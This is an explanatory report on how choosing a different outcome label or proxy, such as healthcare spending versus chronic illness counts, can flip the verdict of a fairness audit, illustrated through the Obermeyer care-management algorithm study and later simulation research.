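# Proxy-dependence diagnostics for fairness: how changing the outcome label or a proxy variable can flip the verdict about equity

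## What an equity check compares, and where proxies enter

Hospitals, lenders and courts use algorithms to score people, then act on the scores. An equity check is a calculation that tests whether those scores are fair to different groups, such as Black and White patients. The auditor either compares the groups with one another or compares the scores with some measure of what people need, then reaches a verdict that the algorithm is fair or that it favours one group.

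No hospital database has a field for need, so auditors use a proxy that is on file, such as spending or diagnoses. Choosing a different proxy from the same files can change the verdict from "fair" to "unfair", or change which group seems to fare worse. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this proxy-dependence in *RISED*, a framework for testing clinical software before hospitals adopt it. They treat a verdict that changes with the measure as a reason to find a better measure.

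### From the construct to the outcome label

A risk score is a number that ranks people by how likely some outcome is, or how large it will be. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the simple example of body mass index, which is weight divided by squared height. A doctor might suspect a risk of diabetes when it is above 30. Most of the scores that people argue about come from models. Developers take past records and choose the features (X), which are facts they will know about a person at the time of the decision, and the outcome label (Y), which is the one recorded variable the model will predict. The ideal score for someone with features x is the average label among everyone who shares those features, r(x) = E[Y | X = x].

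An organisation can turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold or by filling a fixed number of places from the highest score down. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, regard a fixed number of places as typical in practice, since an employer cannot hire everyone a model rates well.

The comparison so far leaves out the construct, which is the thing the decision-maker cares about but cannot record directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, took the term from the social sciences, and their examples include socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one, and the outcome label is nearly always a proxy for the construct. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and supervisors' reviews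 as a proxy for job performance. Even loan default depends on how many months of missed payments the lender decides to count as default.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, collected cases from their own audits. They call the construct the "ideal target" and the outcome label the "actual target". Some of their cases:

| Decision | Construct | Outcome label | Why the two can part differently by group |
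|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of acuity and of the resources the patient will use | Resource use varies with race and insurance at the same acuity |
| Clinic scheduling | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to getting there |
| Preventive care | Onset of a disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the physician, the hospital's billing and the insurance |
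| Reading knee X-rays | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups |

The last column matters most. A proxy can be wrong about individuals and still be good for comparing groups, as long as its errors average out the same way in both groups. Jacobs and Wallach explain this with height. Ruler readings scatter around the true value, so their errors cancel out over enough readings. On dating sites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Comparing the sexes with those self-reported heights would give the true gap plus the difference between the two average exaggerations, even with more data.

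Label bias is error in the outcome label that differs systematically between groups. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the term this way, while Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use it for any measurement error in the outcome. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense, because only that sense concerns comparisons between groups. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), fairly weak label bias sometimes harmed a disadvantaged group so much that it would have done better if the developers had left it out of the training data.

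### Three checks

The selection-rate gap is the difference between two groups' shares of people selected. If a programme takes 6% of group A and 4% of group B, the gap is 2 percentage points. Some auditors use the ratio instead and require at least 0.8, by analogy with a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. Here the ratio is 0.67, which fails. The calculation uses no outcome label, so label bias can't affect the check itself, but it also leaves out need. If B is much sicker than A, equal rates would be a poor goal for a health programme. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a selection-rate gap "probably the most common (and least rigorous) notion of unfairness".

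Need comes in with the test of equal outcomes at equal scores, which statisticians call sufficiency. People with the same score should have the same average outcome in every group:

E[Y | R = r, group A] = E[Y | R = r, group B], for every score r.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues applied this form of the test to a real care-management algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The auditor sorts people into bins by score, averages the outcome in each bin for each group, and plots a line per group. If the lines coincide, the score passes. If B's line for illness runs above A's, patients from B are sicker on average than patients from A with the same score, so the score is too harsh on B.

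"Harsh" is the right word only if a high score brings something good. Paulus and Kent distinguish predictions that help hand out a scarce benefit, where people want to rank high, from predictions that target something coercive, such as a child abuse investigation, where people want to rank low. The same gap between the lines therefore has opposite meanings in the two settings.

A model will usually pass this check when the auditor uses the same label the developers trained it on. *Classification* illustrates this with census data from California, Texas and Florida. A random forest, a standard type of model, predicted income with nearly perfect agreement between scores and outcomes in each of the three largest racial groups, although nobody had tried to make it fair. This is expected whenever the features allow a model to detect group membership. So a pass against the training label is evidence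 that the model learned that label, but hardly any evidence about the construct the label stands for. This is presumably what Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) mean in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* when they describe bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds.

The remaining check correlates scores with a need proxy, which is a proxy for need used only to check a model, not to train it. Bellibatlu and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of people by score matches their ranking by the need proxy. It ranges from +1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

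A single correlation over the whole population ignores group membership, though, so it can be high even when one group loses out. Suppose three people from group A have 2, 4 and 6 illnesses, three from group B have 3, 5 and 7, and each trio gets a low, a middle and a high score in that order. The correlation between score and illness is 0.96, yet at every score the person from B has one more illness than the person from A. The same framework therefore also compares average score with average need group by group.

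Finding an unbiased proxy for need is hard even for specialists. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend independent measures such as triage severity levels and nurses' acuity scores, but Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues rate the standard American triage scale as having a high risk of bias (first row of the table above).

Equity checks can also contradict each other when the label stays the same. In a numerical example from Paulus and Kent, a test catches 80% of true cases and clears 80% of non-cases in two groups, so its error rates are equal. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other have the condition, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it in the first group and about 63% in the second. Equal error rates here rule out equal outcomes at equal scores. An auditor therefore has to keep the check the same to attribute a changed verdict to a proxy.

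### Three ways to run a check again

The cleanest way to rerun an equity check is to keep the model and its scores fixed and change only the label the scores are compared against. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as changing the vertical axis. The scores stay on the horizontal axis, and the auditor replaces the count of chronic conditions with blood pressure, cholesterol or another laboratory value. Every patient keeps the same rank, so any change in the verdict comes from the change of label.

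Retraining is a bigger intervention because developers fit a new model to a new label, which moves people up and down the list. *FairTargetSim* (2024) simulates this for hiring. Users define a good applicant in two ways and compare the resulting models, which often differ sharply in the gender, age, education and nationality of the applicants they select. On a healthcare dataset, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the choice of label can change who gets selected considerably more than the choice among nearly equally accurate models of one label. When a verdict changes after retraining, the cause may be the new model or, if the auditor also switched the label used in the check, the new label. The auditor can separate these causes by testing the old and new models against the same label.

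An auditor can also change how people are assigned to groups while leaving scores and labels untouched. Many organisations hold no data on race, in which case the playbook suggests estimating it from surname and address. The result is imputed race, a probability of belonging to a racial group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the group differences in such an audit are weighted mixtures of the true ones, because some members of each group are counted in the other.

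Which re-run can affect which check follows from the definitions:

| Check | Same model, new label or need proxy | Retrained model | New assignment to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Cannot change | Can change | Can change |
| Equal outcomes at equal scores | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Correlation of scores with a need proxy, whole population | Can change | Can change | Cannot change |

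An organisation that monitors only selection rates could therefore swap labels all day without ever learning that its label is biased.

### One score, two verdicts

Suppose a clinic offers extra nursing support to patients with high scores. Among patients with one particular score, those in group A average 4 chronic illnesses, and the health system spends $2,500 a year on each, or $10,000 per patient. Those in group B average 5 illnesses at $1,600 each, or $8,000 per patient.

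Two auditors check the same patients, and both do the arithmetic correctly. The first uses spending as the label, finds that patients from B have $2,000 less spending at the same score, and concludes that the score is too generous to B. The second counts illnesses, finds that patients from B have one more illness at the same score, and concludes that the score is too harsh on B.

The condition for this to happen is short. Let N_A and N_B be average need at the score, and let k_A and k_B be spending per unit of need. Average spending is then k_A × N_A in one group and k_B × N_B in the other. Say B has the greater need. Spending points the wrong way when

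k_A × N_A > k_B × N_B,

and dividing both sides by k_B × N_A gives

k_A / k_B > N_B / N_A.

The left side is the ratio of the spending factors, 2,500 / 1,600 = 1.56, and the right side is the inverse ratio of needs, 5 / 4 = 1.25. The left side is larger, so the sign reverses. B's extra illness raises its spending by 25%, but its lower spending per illness reduces it by 36%, so B's spending is lower overall.

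Varying B's spending per illness, with everything else fixed, gives the whole range of outcomes:

| Spending per illness in B | k_A / k_B | B's average spending (A: $10,000) | Verdict by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1.00 | $12,500 | Too harsh on B |
| $2,200 | 1.14 | $11,000 | Too harsh on B, by less |
| $2,000 | 1.25 | $10,000 | Fair |
| $1,600 | 1.56 | $8,000 | Too generous to B |

The verdict by illness is "too harsh on B" in every row. In the $2,200 row, spending is already a biased label, but it gives the same verdict. The $2,000 row shows a verdict flip, where changing the label changes the conclusion from unfair to fair. The $1,600 row shows a sign reversal, a verdict flip in which the direction also changes, so that the other group appears favoured. (For a correlation, a sign reversal means that it turns negative.) The real care-management algorithm produced a verdict flip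 without a sign reversal.

In practice, auditors allow some tolerance, which widens the "fair" row into a range. If a difference of up to 5% counts as equal, the check passes when group B's spending per illness is between $1,900 and $2,100.

The condition also implies that small true gaps are the easiest to reverse. If B's need were only 5% greater than A's, a spending factor 6% higher in A would reverse the verdict.

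The algebra requires few assumptions, because k is average spending divided by average need in a group at a given score and can always be calculated, whatever caused the difference in spending. Since k can vary with the score, switching between spending and need can reverse the verdict at high scores but not at low ones.

If the model were retrained on each auditor's preferred label, the two versions would prioritize different patients. When the features reveal group membership well enough, a model that predicts spending will rank these patients from A above those from B, and a model that predicts illness will rank them below. Each model could then pass the test of equal outcomes at equal scores when checked against the label it was trained to predict.

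The illness count is also a proxy, so we can't assume that it is right and spending is wrong. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that patients must visit a clinic to be diagnosed. If doctors had missed one in six illnesses among patients from B and none among those from A, the true averages would be 6 for B and 4 for A, and the score would disadvantage B more than the records suggest. If they had instead missed one in five in A and none in B, both groups would average 5, and the score would be fair.

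## Selecting patients for extra care: spending against illness

The invented clinic is a simplified version of a real practice. Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

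In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of one of the most widely used tools. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's output, but this team also had the inputs, the training label and the patients' later medical records, so they could run the same check with several labels. Their paper doesn't name the tool, but New York regulators and a Senate committee chairman later identified it as a product of Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

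### What the score predicted

The records covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, so a lack of insurance can't explain the results.

Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer excluded race. The outcome label was the patient's total medical spending in the year ahead.

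The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems generally assume that these are the patients with the greatest health needs, and the developer used spending as a proxy for need. The audit tests only the substitution of spending for need. If a care team cannot help some very sick patients, selecting patients by need would still give some places to the wrong people, even if need were measured perfectly.

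The hospital's system automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received background information and considered whether the patient would benefit.

### One set of scores, three kinds of label

Obermeyer and colleagues kept the scores fixed and tested whether groups with equal scores had equal outcomes, measuring outcomes first by spending and then by the number of active chronic conditions.

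| Label | Position on the score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm looks fair when judged by spending, since Black patients cost 3% more than White patients at the median score and 4% more in the top 5%, both within the 5% tolerance from the earlier example. But it clearly fails when judged by illness. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had on average one more chronic condition than White patients with the same score, or 26% more.

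The paper also compares blood pressure and laboratory results, which show how severe a disease is. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the paper calculates that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. It also reports higher LDL ("bad") cholesterol at the same score. This is the weakest of the five measures, because the two groups' averages over the whole sample are almost identical (103.0 mg/dL for Black patients and 103.4 for White patients).

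The explanation is that less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with similar levels of illness. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

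Raw totals don't show this, because the average Black patient in the sample cost more than the average White patient, $8,442 against $7,540. But Black patients also had more active conditions on average, 1.9 against 1.2, so spending per condition was about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. Poorer patients can struggle to get care even with insurance, because of transport, work or child care. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination or through patients' trust in their doctors. The paper cites a randomised trial in Oakland in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The audit can't separate these causes, but the verdict doesn't depend on which one is responsible.

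Measuring spending instead of illness changed the verdict without reversing the direction of the gap, because the groups differed slightly less in spending per condition than in number of conditions. Near the top of the score, Black patients had 1.26 times as many conditions as White patients and about 1.04 times the spending. White patients' spending per condition was therefore roughly 1.21 times that of Black patients. Had that ratio exceeded 1.26, Black patients would have had lower spending than White patients, and the gap in spending would have reversed. The two ratios are close because training on spending pushes the groups' spending at each score towards equality, which makes the illness gap about as large as the gap in spending per condition.

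### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, even though Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample.

The estimate comes from a simulation that compares a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swaps them if the Black patient has more chronic conditions. The simulation repeats this until the patients at the margin are equally sick.

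Suppose three White patients above the line have 1, 2 and 5 conditions, and three Black patients below it have 6, 4 and 1. The patient with 6 conditions replaces the one with 1, and the patient with 4 replaces the one with 2. The swapping then stops, because the remaining White patient has 5 conditions and the remaining Black patient has 1.

This procedure gives a generous estimate for two reasons. It uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. It also never lets a sick White patient below the line displace anyone above it. The 46.5% therefore gives a good idea of how many sick Black patients the algorithm had ranked below healthier White ones, but it doesn't reliably predict whom a better algorithm would select.

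### Retraining on other labels

A more realistic figure comes from three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained themselves. They fitted all three in the same way on two thirds of the hospital's data, without using race, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

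For each model, the table describes the patients in the top 3% of scores:

| Training label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching only the training label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share. Each of the last three columns shows how all three models perform against a single label.

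The switch has a price, but it's smaller than one might expect. The illness model's top group accounts for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. On avoidable costs the two are almost level, at 18.2% and 18.7%. Avoidable costs are arguably what a hospital hoping to save money should look at, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and actually increases spending on primary care and help at home. (Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later re-analysed the case with race added to the model.)

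Doctors could in principle have corrected the ranking. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes UnitedHealth's response that the score was "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's own knowledge of the patient.

At this hospital, that knowledge made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each score level, at the real enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a statistically indistinguishable share. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors weren't solely responsible. Other hospitals may have used the score more carefully.

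### Illness that nobody recorded

The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, so, like the illness count at the invented clinic, it leaves out conditions doctors haven't diagnosed.

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues use diabetes to illustrate the problem. They trained a risk model on data from a national health survey that gave participants a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. Using both the test results and the answers, they could count people with undiagnosed diabetes. They warn that a model trained only on the diagnosis question could underestimate risk in groups with less access to healthcare.

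*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how such errors get into training data. Developers often count a patient with no test result as not having the disease. The recorded label is then correct for tested patients and always negative for everyone else. The paper uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference among patients with equal risk.

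Their simulations measured the harm from undertesting by the gap between groups in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The gap grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but it never exceeded 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group, which had fewer cases to miss. Black patients in the care-management data were sicker on average, so undertesting them would be harmful in this way.

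Chang and colleagues also looked at about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely than White patients to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The researchers note that this doesn't prove undertesting, since the two groups may have had different risks.

Missed illness among Black patients would strengthen the 2019 verdict, as it did for group B at the clinic. Errors in the records would weaken the verdict only if they overcounted illness in Black patients or missed more of it in White patients. This is possible because every visit is a chance to record a diagnosis, and although Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), they had nearly twice as many emergency visits.

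The laboratory measures largely deal with this possibility. A blood pressure reading doesn't depend on which codes a doctor enters, so overcoding can't produce a gap of 5.7 mmHg. The measures help less with unequal testing, because an average HbA1c includes only patients whose doctors ordered the test. If doctors tested Black patients only once they seemed seriously ill, the tested patients would be sicker than Black patients in general, and the measured gap would be too large. Unequal testing affects blood pressure less because clinics take it routinely, but the readings still exclude people who never come in.

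Several measures with different weaknesses show bias in the same direction, so that direction is hard to doubt. The size of the bias is less certain, because the retrained illness model was also trained on recorded conditions. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the model's 26.7% is probably too low.

### Comparing labels before building a model

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* breaks this kind of audit into steps any health organisation can follow. The organisation writes down the ideal target (here, health need) and the actual target (spending), then checks whether groups with the same score differ on a measure closer to the ideal. The audit requires a finished model, because it compares groups at the same score.

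*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method for comparing labels earlier, using a small sample of the data. The method trains an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then reconstructs them, on samples of increasing size from each group and tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls. The shape of that curve is used to estimate how many examples a model needs to learn the group's data. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of this estimate, so a higher value means that a group is harder to learn.

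They tried this on the three labels from the 2019 study, with a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. For each label, they compared AEq between the Black and White patients it placed at high risk. With total cost as the label, the difference was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). On the logarithmic scale, this means one group needs about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With chronic conditions as the label, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

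The paper concludes that Black and White patients at high risk are similar when the label is illness and dissimilar when it is cost, which agrees with the original audit. This agreement is not independent confirmation, though. The paper used only public data, and the hospital's records are confidential, so the data were presumably the synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues released.

AEquity also measures something different from need. Two groups could be equally easy to learn under a label that understates illness in one of them, and a real medical difference between groups could raise a false alarm. Even the favourable result doesn't rule out a difference of 0.16, about a third of the difference under total cost. Among low-risk patients, AEq differed significantly by race under all three labels, although the difference was smallest for chronic conditions. Gulamali and colleagues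 acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference, and that once it flags a label, someone still has to find a better one. The method is probably most useful as a low-effort warning that a label needs a proper audit.

### What companies and regulators did next

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one of its measures, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction. The change was experimental, and the researchers hoped the company would build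 it into a future version.

In October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the algorithm's results were unlawful "whether intentional or not", Fierce Healthcare reported. They asked the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The departments don't appear to have published any outcome. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to major insurers.

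Four years later, Obermeyer (2024) credited the senators' letters with "a great impact" but said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". In this written testimony for the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, he said that many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". He asked public insurance programmes to pay for an algorithm only if its developer states plainly what it predicts, and he called for accuracy tests on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. Stating the target would help more than testing accuracy in this case, because the Optum algorithm would have passed an accuracy test against its real target, spending.

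Hospitals may not be able to do the checking themselves. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the printed record of the February 2024 hearing, Mark Sendak of the Health AI Partnership said most healthcare organisations lacked the staff and technical infrastructure to adopt AI safeguards. Wyden, who chaired the hearing, complained that the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not really oversee these systems.

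Later in 2024 HHS issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. According to Fierce Healthcare, the rule covers tools for "risk prediction" and "allocation of resources", and a care-management score is used for both. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that hospitals and insurers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026) announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

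Federal policy then moved the other way under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. Until July 2026, HHS regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one racial group more than another. HHS ended liability for disparate impact with a final rule that took effect immediately. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

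This matters for label bias because the care-management audit found a harmful effect and no sign of intent. The developer had left race out of the model and chosen a label that most of the industry used. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, notes that the new rule changes only Title VI. The 2024 requirement to look for discrimination in decision tools therefore still stands, but it's unclear how strictly HHS will enforce it against hospitals whose algorithms are unintentionally biased.

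## Experiments in which the true outcome is known or assumed

The care-management audit compared spending with recorded illness, but it had no measure of true health to check either against. Researchers can instead simulate the true outcome, derive proxies from it, and test whether an auditor who had only the proxies would reach the right verdict.

### When a verdict on a proxy carries over

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) distinguishes between proxies that result from the true outcome and proxies that cause it.

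A downstream proxy is a result of the true outcome. For example, spending is downstream of illness because illness leads to treatment, which costs money. A downstream proxy is unbiased if people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of proxy values in every group. Spending fails this condition if equally ill patients cost less in one group than in another.

An upstream proxy is a cause of the true outcome. Medical trials use such proxies when the true outcome would take years to appear, for example by measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. An upstream proxy is unbiased if people with the same proxy value have the same distribution of true outcomes in every group. If one group suffered more strokes at the same blood pressure, blood pressure would be a biased proxy for stroke.

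The table shows what an auditor can conclude about the true outcome after testing a score for equal outcomes at equal scores on a proxy:

| Proxy | Always follows | Follows only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | Fails on the proxy, so fails on the true outcome | Passes on the proxy, so passes on the true outcome |
| Downstream, biased | Nothing | Passes on the proxy, so fails on the true outcome |
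| Upstream, unbiased | Passes on the proxy, so passes on the true outcome | Fails on the proxy, so fails on the true outcome |
| Upstream, biased | Nothing | Passes on the proxy, so fails on the true outcome |

Some algebra explains the result for unbiased downstream proxies. Take everyone in a group with a particular score, and let p be the share who truly have the outcome. Suppose the proxy is positive for a share t of the people who have the outcome and a share f of those who don't, and that t and f are the same in both groups. The share with a positive proxy is then f + (t − f)p. Subtracting one group from the other gives

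gap in the proxy = (t − f) × gap in the true outcome.

If a proxy has the same true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) in each group, a gap in the proxy can only come from a gap in the true outcome. Finding no gap in the proxy is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy shrinks the gap. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7 points. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.5, it appears as half a point, which most audits would miss. A crude proxy can also hide a gap completely. If it records only whether a patient has any chronic illness, a group of patients with one illness each looks the same as a group with three each.

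With a biased proxy, t or f differs between the groups, so the bias can create, hide or reverse a gap. A score that passes on such a proxy will normally fail on the true outcome, unless the bias happens to have no effect among people with equal scores. If the score fails on a biased proxy, the auditor can't infer whether it would pass or fail on the true outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact assumptions to future work, but these assumptions mainly rule out cases in which separate effects happen to cancel out.

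Even the results in the "always" column hold only if the model's features affect the later variable solely through the earlier one. For spending, this means the features affect cost only by affecting illness. Real data often violate this condition. For example, a patient's type of insurance can change the bill for the same illness.

### Four simulations

To test the table, the researchers simulated four situations. For each one, they drew 10,000 people, trained one model per label on half of them with group membership as an input, and tested the models on the other half.

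| Proxies in the simulation | Model trained on a biased proxy | Model trained on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two unbiased and one biased, all downstream | Fails on the true outcome and on both unbiased proxies | Passes on both unbiased proxies, fails on the biased one |
| Biased upstream, unbiased downstream | Fails on the true outcome and on the unbiased proxy | Passes on the unbiased proxy, fails on the biased one |
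| Unbiased upstream, biased downstream | Fails on the true outcome and on the unbiased proxy | Passes on the unbiased proxy, fails on the biased one |
| Biased upstream, biased downstream | Fails on the true outcome | Fails on both proxies |

The last row is the most worrying for auditors because a model that had learned the true outcome looked unfair by every measure an auditor would have had.

In the simulation with three downstream proxies, the noisier of the two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap, as the algebra predicts. The published formulas imply that a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 2 points on the cleaner proxy and less than 1 point on the noisier one, which is smaller than the sampling error with 5,000 test cases.

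However, the simulated bias was extreme. By the same formulas, the biased label was positive for 90% of people without the outcome in one group and 50% in the other. A model that learned to predict this label well would give scores between 90% and 98% in the first group and between 50% and 82% in the second, so few people in one group would have the same score as anyone in the other. The simulations illustrate the logic of the check, but they don't show how well it works when the bias is subtle.

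### Adding race to a spending model

Mhasawade and colleagues also returned to the care-management case, using the 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained their own model to predict spending and, like the original developer, left out race. They treated spending as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one.

At the 55th percentile of the score, where the hospital began referring patients to their doctors, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. The two labels therefore lead to opposite verdicts about equity, a reversal that nearly occurred with the original algorithm.

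Someone who trusted the spending label might try to fix the model by adding race as a feature. When the researchers did this, the spending gap at the 55th percentile closed, but the illness gap widened.

In the invented clinic, spending per illness was $2,500 in group A and $1,600 in group B. If the groups are equally large and equally ill, a model whose only feature is the number of illnesses predicts the average, $2,050 per illness, for both groups. Everyone with a score of $10,250 then has 5 illnesses, so the score passes when the outcome is illness. It fails when the outcome is spending, because those patients cost $12,500 in group A and $8,000 in group B.

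Once the model can use group membership, it predicts each group's spending correctly. At a score of $10,000, a patient from A now has 4 illnesses, while patients from B have an average of 6.25. The score therefore passes a fairness test based on spending but fails one based on illness, so adding group membership has created the unfairness that an auditor should worry about. In the synthetic hospital data, an illness gap existed even before the researchers added race, probably because features such as past costs already reflected part of the difference.

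Whether a model should use race therefore depends partly on the label. Adding race can correct predictions that are wrong for one group if the label is unbiased, but it helps the model reproduce the label's bias more precisely if the label is biased.

The analysis assumes that the count of chronic conditions is unbiased, but there is evidence against this. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) estimates health from several imperfect measures, then checks whether each measure differs by race among people with the same estimated health. The number of active chronic conditions differed strongly by race. Costs also differed, and were 21.9% higher for White patients than for Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). Avoidable costs and kidney failure differed little.

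This method can't show which measure is right, because it compares each one with an estimate of health built from all of them. If most of the measures miss illness in the same group, the estimate will miss it too. But the method's results do mean that the size of the illness gap in the re-analysis is uncertain.

### Damaging the labels on purpose

Another way to know the truth is to start with good labels and damage some of them. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) did this with models that outline objects in pictures. Doctors use similar models to outline tumours, and annotators may draw the training outlines too tightly or too loosely when a lesion contrasts poorly with the patient's skin.

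The main experiment used 30,000 pictures of faces with known outlines. The researchers left the men's outlines alone and shrank some of the women's. They measured accuracy by overlap, which is the area inside both the predicted and the reference outline divided by the area inside either. The gap is the men's average overlap minus the women's, in percentage points:

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured against the recorded outlines | Gap measured against the true outlines |
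|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

When half of the women's recorded outlines were too small, the model still drew fairly accurate outlines for women. Checking it against the recorded outlines made it look worse than it was, and the measured gap was about twice the true one. When all of the women's recorded outlines were too small, the model learned to draw small outlines that matched them almost perfectly, so the measured gap nearly disappeared when the true gap was largest. For the same reason, a model trained to predict spending passes when an auditor checks it against spending.

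Between 50% and 75%, the recorded gap fell slightly while the true gap tripled. An auditor tracking the recorded figure would have reported progress.

The kind of error matters too. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 training images, the researchers compared four kinds, with one training run for each:

| Error in the outlines | Recorded gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the women's shrunk | 11.9 | 10.7 |
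| Half of the women's enlarged | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Half of the women's given wavy edges | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 85% of the women's and 65% of the men's shrunk, by varying amounts | 0.7 | 8.9 |

The last row shows a simulated team of four annotators with different habits, who usually shrank the women's outlines more than the men's. Because both groups' records were wrong, comparing them hid almost all of the gap.

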